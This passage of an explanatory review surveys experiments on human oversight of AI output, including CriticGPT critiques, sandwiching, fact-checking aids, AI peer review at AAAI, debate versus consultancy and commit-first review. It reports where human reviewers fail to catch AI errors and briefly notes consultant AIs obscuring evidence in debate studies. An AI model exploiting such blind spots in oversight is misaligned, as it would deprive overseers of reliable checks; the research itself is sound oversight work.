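Saunders and colleagues first asked people to compare summaries, using the combined judgment of five unaided people as the standard. Critiques written by people made a single contractor more accurate. Critiques written by the model helped only slightly, within the noise. The researchers then switched to counting flaws, because detecting an effect with comparisons took far more labelling. Their better-known result therefore comes from the flaw-counting task, where they expected a critique's effect to be easiest to measure.

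McAleese and colleagues ran a stricter test with solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions had passed the contest's tests, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't spot the bugs. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each problem, but used only one critique per solution.

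We would expect this result from a critique with low coverage, since an objection to a variable name doesn't help a reviewer find a fault in the algorithm. The result is also awkward for scalable oversight, because contractors were less accurate on the harder problems and so most needed help there, but the critic was least able to find the bugs in that code.

Results were more encouraging for ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT objected to one of these answers, a contractor reviewed it again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

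The fourfold difference exaggerates how much a critique improves people's judgment of a given answer, because the 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT objected to, and these were probably worse than average. If it had objected to half of the answers, for example, and contractors would have lowered their ratings for none of the others, the rate over all answers would be 12%. No one independently checked that the lower ratings were right, either. The result is still good evidence that a critic can direct people to answers worth a second look.

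Both OpenAI experiments used models that are now old, and later work has not consistently confirmed their results. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, for instance, AI-written research questions did not help people check GPT-4's answers. Stronger critics should point out a larger share of errors, which helps reviewers, but a stronger model's own errors may also be harder to explain to them.

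### When a person and a model beat both

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known case of complementarity in scalable oversight. The study used sandwiching, a design in which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers out of the model, and the researchers then use experts or an answer key to check how well they did.

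Participants answered four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialist subjects, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. They had only five minutes to consult a story. They could ask the model anything in a chat, including to criticise an answer.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
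| Model alone, with its best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On each task, people with the model did much better than either they or the model did alone. They described sensible techniques for using it. On the exam questions, some asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, or restarted the chat to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

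Each task had only four participants, however. Bowman and colleagues had excluded the best unaided performer in each group, who scored 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories, because the design requires people who know less than the model. Including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, still well below the aided scores. So the exclusions don't explain the gain over unaided work, but they removed the two people the model was most likely to hinder.

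Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which let them see which techniques worked. A real overseer wouldn't get that feedback. The model made people more accurate, but they were sometimes very sure of wrong answers. On the 84 exam questions where the group's combined answer had 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

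Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the chat records and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. Someone who does this can score higher than she or the model would alone, without detecting any of the model's mistakes on unfamiliar subjects.

Their evidence is that longer conversations went with worse results on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a replication by Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If the gain came from cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to go with better results. On the story questions, conversation length made no significant difference.

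This evidence is not very strong by itself. People talk longer about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so the pattern could appear even if each extra message helped. Recchia and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

A rough calculation makes their explanation more convincing, at least for the exams. Suppose that a participant knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right. Her unaided accuracy is then

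k + (1 − k)/4

Setting this equal to 57% gives a k of about 43%. Now suppose that she accepts the model's answer to everything she doesn't know, and that the model is right on a share q of those questions. Her accuracy becomes

k + (1 − k)·q

If q is 57%, the model's overall accuracy, she would score about 76%. The participants scored 75%, so deferring blindly on unfamiliar questions would be enough to produce the whole result. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, but participants scored 77%, perhaps because they could check the model's quotations against the text.

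The calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions a person can't answer as on questions she can. It probably does worse, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models. Deferral would then explain less of the gain. People can also be wrong about what they know. So the calculation shows only that the result doesn't require skill at detecting the model's errors, and participants may still have used some.

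The distinction affects how useful reviewers will be as models improve. Under this strategy, a person's gain over the model is k·(1 − q) if her knowledge is unrelated to the model's. With k at 43%, the gain is 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time, but only 4 points when it is right 90% of the time. The gain falls to zero if the model knows everything she knows. Someone who can find errors in a subject she doesn't know would still be useful then, but Bowman's experiment isn't good evidence that people can do this.

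### The average result, and good advice that people reject

Bowman's result is also unusual. In a meta-analysis of experiments from 2020 to 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Recchia and colleagues report in their summary of it that the loss appeared in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

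People and AI together typically did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but they typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people are reasonably good at judging advice when they know more than the adviser. When they know less, they have to guess which parts of the advice to reject.

Reviewers working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than they would unaided, as the contractors with CriticGPT did. If a company would never let an AI approve code by itself, the relevant comparison is with unaided review.

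Radiology studies give some idea of how much people lose by rejecting good advice. In one study of chest X-rays, software found 117 lesions that readers had first missed, but the readers accepted only 78 of those findings and so still missed a third of the lesions. In a study of prostate cancer, readers caught 61.4% of cases both with and without an aid, though the aid did better alone. Both are cases of under-reliance, as with the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal's team.

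Readers have reason to be cautious if most of the marks they see are false. But if they kept rejecting true marks at the rate in the chest X-ray study, they would still miss a third of the lesions they had missed at first, even if the software marked every lesion.

### Does human work improve as the model does?

A trial of office work suggests that people may pass on none of a model's improvements. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers complete professional tasks with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%.

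Quality seems to have followed a different pattern, according to a blog summary by Fuqua (2026), *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*. On a seven-point scale, experts gave unassisted people's work an average of about 3.5. The strongest models working alone averaged above 6 on tasks that didn't require many steps of tool use. People working with a model averaged around 4.35, whether the model was weak or strong. They improved on the weaker models' work but did worse than the stronger models alone.

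On these figures, people with the strongest models achieved only about a third of the available improvement. Fuqua blames human review, arguing that people edit unfamiliar but better work until it looks like what they are used to. That may be right, but the averages don't establish it. The participants were completing tasks with a model's help, not approving or rejecting finished work. Some may have asked for help with only part of a task, or left out information that the model had when it worked alone. They would then have submitted weaker work without rejecting a better version.

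To find out, researchers would have to compare the text each participant received from the model with the text they submitted, and see whether editing made it worse. The figures also don't show that human involvement is worthless, because people with a model did better than people without one. Stronger models also saved time, even though they didn't improve the work.

The trial also provides little evidence about critiques. A person given a model's report can replace it with her own, whereas a critique leaves the work unchanged and identifies particular points for her to check. She may find it easier to accept a specific correction than to recognise that a whole report is better than the one she would have written.

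### An AI review for every paper at a conference

The largest trial of critiques in real use took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two by people (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI review contained no score or recommendation. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers went on to the second round, and later reviewers could consider it in their discussions.

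The organisers received 5,834 survey responses in which authors and committee members rated individual AI and human reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale for identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Contractors saw much the same combination of thoroughness and false objections in CriticGPT.

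Committee members also answered questions about what the AI review had added.

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

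The first two answers suggest that people and the AI notice different problems, which is necessary for the two together to outperform either alone. But few committee members said the AI review had changed their minds. They may have rejected good objections, or the objections may have been right but too minor to affect a decision. Someone who had already decided to reject a paper for one serious flaw would have no reason to change her evaluation when the AI found a second.

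The survey responses are also opinions from people who chose to respond, and people may not notice when a review has influenced them. Every paper had an AI review, so there is no comparison group without one. The survey therefore can't show whether committee members caught more errors with the AI review than they would have without it, or whether they stopped looking for the kinds of problem the AI usually covers.

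Biswas and colleagues measured what share of weaknesses the AI reviews caught, but their test did not involve human reviewers. They had a language model insert 783 weaknesses into papers from the previous year's conference, and another model judged whether the AI review identified each one. The AI reviews caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for reviews that a language model wrote from a single prompt. They did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on problems with a paper's significance (45%), such as its place in earlier research.

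Part of that last gap arose while the system was writing its review. A separate stage that checked only for problems of significance found 53% of them, but the final text left some of these out. In their written comments, respondents also complained most often about weak judgment of novelty, significance and impact. So at least in this case, people seem to have noticed where the critique was weakest, and a reviewer with limited time would do well to start there.

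## How does the form of the critique change what reviewers catch?

The form of a critique matters most when the machine is wrong. In an experiment with nine kinds of AI help for fact-checkers, people who saw the AI's verdict and its reasoning did much worse than unaided people on the sentences it had misjudged. People who saw only its search results and the passages it had quoted did about as well as unaided people on those sentences, and better on the rest. There is less evidence about how long a critique should be, how certain it should sound and whether it should list its own gaps.

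### Verdicts, reasons and quotations

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues ran the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They asked online participants whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The sentences came from answers to real users, and trained fact-checkers had already labelled them. A representative sentence, from an answer about green lakes, is "these elements act as fertilizers for algae", which refers to phosphorus and nitrogen and is accurate.

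The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they meant for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached this verdict, so 50% meant an even split.

Jain's team could then show people some of these steps and hide others. They compared ten groups of about 72 participants. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a "debate" made up of two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

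The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results only | about 71% | about 64% | 69% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
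| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Debate | about 69% | about 58% | 65% |

The figures marked "about" come from converting the paper's regression results and overall averages into percentages, so they may be off by a point or two.

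Quotations, reasoning and a verdict together had the largest effects in both directions, raising accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowering it by about 16 where it was wrong. Accuracy on all 280 sentences rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance.

The AI misjudged sentences in two ways. It called some false sentences accurate, which left their errors unmentioned, and it objected to some true ones. Jain and colleagues pool the two, so we can't tell how much of the 16-point loss comes from missed errors.

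It is less clear whether a verdict alone does harm. People who saw only the verdict, or who saw reasoning without a verdict, were right on somewhere between 53% and 57% of the sentences that the AI misjudged, which is lower than the unaided rate but not significantly. When people saw the confidence figure beside the verdict, the drop was significant, though the difference between these groups may be small.

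People who saw the confidence figure next to the reasoning and verdict did about as badly on the AI's mistakes as people who didn't see the figure. It was always low on these sentences and fairly accurate, and the instructions explained that it was roughly the chance that the AI had reached the right rating. Perhaps a detailed explanation with sources is more persuasive than a number that casts doubt on it.

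Paying people for accuracy didn't help much either. In a further test, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided people's accuracy on the sentences that the AI had misjudged rose from 61% to 67%, but people with the quotations, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse, at about 40%.

Quotations without a conclusion were the only kind of help that improved accuracy overall. They save people some of the work of finding sources but still leave people to make the judgment. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the quotations themselves are misleading, because Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, and a wrong verdict can rest on good quotations.

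Neither search results alone nor the debate significantly helped or harmed people. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. The study's timings are evidence against this, at least for the search results, because every kind of help slowed people down and search results alone slowed them most. People may have read the results carefully but learned little that they wouldn't have found themselves. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so a better debate might have helped more.

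The best form also depends on how often the AI is right. Let q be the share of its verdicts that are right, g the gain in accuracy where it is right and l the loss where it is wrong. The overall change is then

q·g − (1 − q)·l

Quotations with the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. Quotations alone raised accuracy by 8 points where the AI was right and by about 2.5 where it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, quotations alone would be better until the AI was right about 74% of the time. Above that, adding the reasoning and verdict would give higher accuracy. The effects would probably change on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues report that some other kinds of help did better than quotations where the AI was more confident.

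Reviewers' overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to whether they should see the AI's verdict. When the AI is nearly always right, people who see its verdict score well mostly by agreeing with it, and they remain poor at catching its few mistakes. A company that employs reviewers to catch those mistakes might still prefer to hide the verdict.

### Giving people only the doubtful cases

Jain's team focused on the 280 doubtful sentences because people judged them more accurately than the AI did. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual unaided people 75.1%. On the doubtful ones, the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The team therefore let the AI decide wherever its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority votes for the rest.

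| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, earlier rounds | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, last round |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| People with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | – | 88.9% |

Dividing the sentences this way gave higher accuracy than either people or the AI achieved alone, which is called complementarity. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones, but it appeared again in the last round. The gain arose because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

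The quotations seemed to add another two points in the earlier rounds, but practice may explain part of that gain. The people with quotations worked later than the unaided group, and anyone from the previous experiments could take part again. In the last round, when the researchers ran both conditions at the same time with more practised people, the quotations added only 0.2 points.

Practice also made the longest critique harmful on average, though it had done no overall damage among beginners. After practice, individuals working unaided had improved from 67% to 74% on the doubtful sentences, while those who saw the critique's quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence scored significantly lower, at 70%.

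When the work is divided by confidence, nobody reviews the sentences the AI is confident about, which contained about 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes. The other 111 or so were in the doubtful sentences, where a person could catch them. This division is still reasonable if the aim is accuracy, because people were less accurate than the AI on the confident sentences and would have overturned more right verdicts than wrong ones. But a company worried about confident mistakes would need another way to find them, such as having specialists check a random sample.

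### Messages instead of marks

Marks on a mammogram draw attention to particular places and can cover part of the image. Software could avoid both problems by showing its result in words beside the image. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar tested this in four experiments with 152 students in total. Each student looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a tumour the researchers had pasted in. The simulated software flagged 20 of the 30 tumours and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

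In two of the experiments, only flagged images had a message, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In the other two, unflagged images also had a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

The students missed more tumours when every image had a message. The gap between their miss rates for unflagged and flagged tumours was also larger, and they were less willing to report a cancer on an unflagged image. It therefore seems better for software to show no message than to give an explicit all-clear. "I found no arithmetic problems" in a code review is the same kind of message, so an AI reviewer should probably leave it out unless its arithmetic checks are very reliable.

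The results on certainty are harder to interpret. Students missed the fewest tumours overall when flagged images read "Cancer Present" and the others had no message. The difference in misses between unflagged and flagged tumours was larger with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely", but this doesn't necessarily favour cautious wording, because a large difference can mean that people caught more of the flagged tumours, not that they missed more of the unflagged ones. When only flagged images had a message, students who saw "Cancer Likely" missed more of the flagged tumours than the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar can't explain this, and it contributes to the apparent effect of the wording, so someone should repeat the experiment before designers act on it.

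None of the students worked without messages, so these experiments don't measure how many tumours they would have found unaided. They do suggest that a critique can strongly influence people without pointing to a particular place. It is therefore unlikely that people over-rely on this kind of software only because its marks draw their attention.

Radiologists may also respond to all-clears. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists in Sweden read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They worked first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with a system that scored every examination and marked suspicious areas. With the AI, they changed 168 individual assessments from positive to negative and six from negative to positive.

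After discussing the cases they had flagged, the radiologists with AI caught 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had caught without it. They also correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, in which cancer is rare, so the AI gave many false all-clears in a set where half the women had cancer. The radiologists saw only one form of output, so the experiment can't show whether the scores, the missing marks or the negative verdicts changed their minds.

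### Four similar ratings after one long critique

A longer critique can cover more errors, and contractors in the experiment by Saunders's team reported more flaws when they had eight objections than when they had four. But a long list might lead all its readers to the same view of the work.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in which four researchers rated a paper after reading a detailed critique of it by ChatGPT 5.1, which gave no rating. A machine-learning conference had already rejected the paper, and the conference's four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four researchers gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and two of them never opened the paper.

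Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique listed so many strengths and weaknesses that it may have anchored the ratings near the borderline. It seems more likely that the four researchers gave similar ratings because they all worked from the same list of points than because they simply adopted the AI's opinion. When Wang's team had ChatGPT rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, and none of the researchers came close. The two who consulted the paper both gave it a 5, so reading it made no obvious difference.

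This kind of agreement could mislead the person making the final decision. Four ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6 look like strong evidence that a paper is borderline. But if all four reviewers relied on the same critique, their ratings may provide little more evidence than a single rating, and all four reviewers could have missed a serious flaw that the critique left out.

The trial can't show whether that happened, because it involved a single paper with no known correct rating and no list of its errors. Unlike the four researchers, the conference reviewers could also revise their ratings after the authors replied. Everyone read the same long critique, so the trial doesn't show that a shorter one would have left more disagreement. To test length, researchers could plant errors in several papers and give some reviewers the full critique and others only its most serious points. They would then count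 how many errors each group catches that neither version mentions.

### One side or both sides

Another way to change a critique is to add an opponent. In the online shop example, a second AI could point out that an earlier function already cleans the input, which would help the programmer reject the false objection about the database query. In research on debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

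In one of the first experiments with human judges, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make people more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the judges could not read in full, and the judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in the consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

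Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with language models as the experts. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often, as Recchia and colleagues describe. But judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. This is the best argument for debate, since it suggests that one-sided advice may become more dangerous as models improve, while two-sided advice becomes more useful.

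Newer studies also favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims correctly 70% of the time after a debate, more often than after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after reading a debate, a significant gain, and went from 51% to 49% after a consultancy.

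The contrast is less firm than it looks. The debate group started below chance, and if many people in it were guessing, guessing again would by itself have brought the group closer to 50%. A significant change in only one group also doesn't establish that the groups differ. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give the final 9-point gap a standard error of nearly 8 points.

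Consultancy is also a harsh comparison, because the researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A real critic should be right more often than that. Suppose that people always did as well as in the first experiment by Recchia's team (82% where the model's first answer was right, 38% where it was wrong). Their overall accuracy would then rise with the model's:

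| Share of the model's answers that are right | People's accuracy after questioning it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 78% |

In a debate between assigned sides, one side always argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so the result doesn't depend on how often the AI would be right by itself. A debate that left people right 70% of the time would do better than a consultant that is right 50% of the time, but worse than a model that is right 90% of the time. So a finding that debate beats consultancy doesn't mean a company should replace a fairly reliable critic with a debate.

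In the fact-checking experiment, presenting both sides removed the harm that the AI's reasoning and verdict did when the AI was wrong, but it also removed the benefit when the AI was right. Recchia's team gave participants two-sided arguments before they questioned the model, and these similarly reduced the model's influence whether it was right or wrong. Debate might have failed in the fact-checking experiment because people could search the web themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes debate's advantage in the hidden-text experiments to debaters revealing evidence that the judge couldn't see.

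Carro's results are a partial exception, because the debaters there had no private text. But they knew far more about the topics than the judges did, so they could still give the judges new information. A sensible guess is that opposing arguments help when they supply new evidence and otherwise mostly make people trust both sides less.

These experiments gave judges both candidate answers, so they test how people handle a wrong judgment, not whether they notice something nobody has raised. Two AI systems could argue at length about the database query without mentioning the currency conversion. To find the rounding mistake, the second AI would need instructions to challenge the first AI's objections and also to look for faults it missed.

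### Critiques that state what they did not check

An AI reviewer could also end its critique with a line such as "I did not check the currency conversion". The closest evidence on whether this helps comes from experiments with vaguer statements. In the fact-checking experiment, everyone who received AI help was warned that "some claims might be missing" and that the summary and evidence could mislead them. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided people where the AI was wrong. The warning may have reduced this harm but didn't remove it, and there was no aided group without the warning to compare. People in the fault-tree experiments also remained largely unaware of the missing branches despite a general warning.

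Information about how often the machine fails may work better. Patterson and Kunar describe an earlier experiment by Kunar and Watson in which people relied less on detection software when it was described as less accurate. They think this was because people searched the images more thoroughly. But a reviewer who knows only that accuracy is low has a reason to check everything again, which is the work the critique was supposed to save. If she knew about a specific gap, she would at least know where to start.

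Readers may assume that anything missing from a list of a critique's gaps has been cleared, as if it were labelled "Cancer Absent". The students who saw explicit labels of that kind missed more tumours. An AI reviewer could reduce this risk by listing the parts it skipped separately from those it read but could easily have misjudged.

A test would need at least two planted errors that the critique doesn't mention, one in a part the AI lists as unchecked and one in a part it read without noticing the error. Researchers could then compare four groups of reviewers: those with no critique, those with the critique alone, those with the critique and a general warning, and those with the critique and the AI's list. The list might help people find the first error but make them more likely to miss the second. Whether the list is worth including would then depend on how many of the errors the AI misses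 are in the parts it lists as unchecked.

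## Do changes to the review procedure help?

Some changes to the review procedure make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but there is little evidence that they help people find the errors a critique leaves out. Having people decide before they see the machine's view looks most promising. In an experiment that tested this and two similar procedures, people accepted fewer of the machine's mistakes, but on the questions it got wrong they still did much worse than people with no machine. Bonuses and general warnings have had small or mixed effects. Planting test errors helps people find rare targets, but mainly targets that resemble the planted ones.

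### Searching before the critique appears

A radiologist who reads a mammogram before turning on the computer's marks searches the whole image in her usual way, and the marks can then add to what she found. If the marks are shown from the start, they can steer her search. In commit-first review, the programmer in the online shop example would likewise list the faults she found in the code change before reading the AI's two comments.

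If she keeps everything on her list, the critique can't make her lose an error she has already found. But she may search less carefully because she knows a critique is coming, or she may drop a fault from her list when the AI doesn't mention it. Let f be the share of the unmentioned errors that she finds in her first search, and k the share of those that she keeps after reading the critique. If she doesn't search again, her final catch of unmentioned errors is

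r = f·k

and the harm is b − f·k. In the invented example with 100 errors, unaided reviewers caught 30% of the unmentioned errors and reviewers with the critique caught 15%. If commit-first reviewers found 27% and kept nine in ten of those, they would end with about 24%, and the harm would fall from 15 points to 6.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested commit-first review as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", steps meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something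 else. Each failure therefore combined an omission with wrong advice, as in the prescribing experiment by Lyell's team.

In the commit-first design, participants chose an answer alone and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the other two forcing designs, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds in one and only on request in the other. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

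| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm where the AI was wrong from 41 points to 22, but participants still lost nearly half of the right answers that people without the AI would have given. They also seem to have done about 5 points worse where the AI was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing first works better than a 30-second wait.

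Commit-first participants answered alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. If they did as well at that stage as people without the AI, and ended up near the 27% average for the forcing designs, they must have abandoned almost half of their right answers. This is a rough inference, because Buçinca and colleagues report only combined figures for the three designs. The procedure might also work better in code review than this estimate suggests. Participants could name only one ingredient, so accepting the AI's answer meant giving up their own, whereas a programmer can add the AI's objection to her list and keep her own.

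Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 when the suggestion appeared immediately. They also trusted the AI slightly less and wanted to use the system slightly less with the forcing designs, but neither difference was significant. Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a review procedure by asking its programmers which they prefer might therefore pick one that catches fewer mistakes.

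### Physicians who diagnosed before or after the AI

A trial with physicians found no advantage in answering before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first wrote their answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted them into the AI along with the case and either revised or kept them.

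The physicians who committed first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. This 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favour of committing first to 8 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

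The AI alone scored close to 90%, so protecting physicians from its mistakes could do little to raise their scores. The scores also combine the AI's good and bad analyses, so they can't show whether committing first helped physicians reject wrong advice or notice what the AI had left out. Physicians who had committed to an answer first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after reading the AI's analysis, but made them worse in 12, or 8% of the total.

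The procedure at least records such losses, because it saves each person's answer before they see the critique. Everett and colleagues used these first answers to measure how well physicians perform without AI. This may slightly understate unaided performance, since everyone in the commit-first group knew they would get a second chance.

Committing first took a little longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. The difference became significant only after the researchers removed six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, which raised the commit-first average to 723 seconds. At least 95% of each group said they enjoyed working with the system and would use it in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, though, so other physicians might be less patient with the extra step.

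Everett and colleagues also conclude from the trial that the physicians' answers sometimes influenced the AI's second opinion, even though the AI had been told to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the physician saw the AI's list first. The 3% is surprisingly low for physicians who had already seen the list, so the exact size of the gap may not mean much. A programmer can easily avoid influencing the AI by having it write its critique before it receives her list.

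### Extra work, early impressions and bonuses

Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures tested three other features of a review procedure by randomly varying whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus. Everyone then judged the same seven further figures, four of them wrong, and the results cover only those seven.

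As described earlier, people who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Beck and colleagues mention only the first effect in the abstract of the 2026 journal version. The extra work probably discouraged some people from rejecting figures. It may also have prevented some mistaken rejections, because a person who has to find the right figure may find that the AI had already given it.

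The equivalent in code review would be to make reviewers write a fix for every fault they report. That might reduce pointless objections, but it would be a poor choice for catching errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that reviewers don't create more work for themselves by rejecting a figure. They did not test this arrangement, which would require more staff.

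Whether the AI got the first three figures all right or all wrong had no meaningful effect on how people judged the rest. This is evidence against the idea that a bad first impression keeps people alert, but three examples may be too few to change people's habits. The radiologists in the mammography experiment by Alberdi's team had learned to use their tool in an earlier trial, which may have given them stronger expectations of it.

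The bonus had no clear effect either. It was worth £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, and only one in ten participants could expect to get it. Beck and colleagues think the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best. A larger reward may help a little. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, payment raised people's accuracy from 9% to 16% when they could consult a model that was usually wrong, compared with 27% for people without the model. But in the fact-checking experiment by Jain's team, a chance to double their pay did not protect people from the AI's mistakes.

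These rewards were for overall accuracy on questions the machine had already answered. None of the experiments rewarded people for finding a fault the machine hadn't raised. A company could pay reviewers for each such fault, though it would then have to check that the faults were real.

### Choosing sceptical reviewers

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants in the emissions experiment answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more of the right figures, but they caught enough wrong ones to be more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues report that attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

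Four of the seven figures were wrong, however, which gave sceptics an advantage they wouldn't have with a better AI. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong figures and 30% of right ones, while a more trusting person rejects 60% and 25%. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the trusting person 66%. If only one figure in twenty is wrong, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the trusting person is right 74% of the time.

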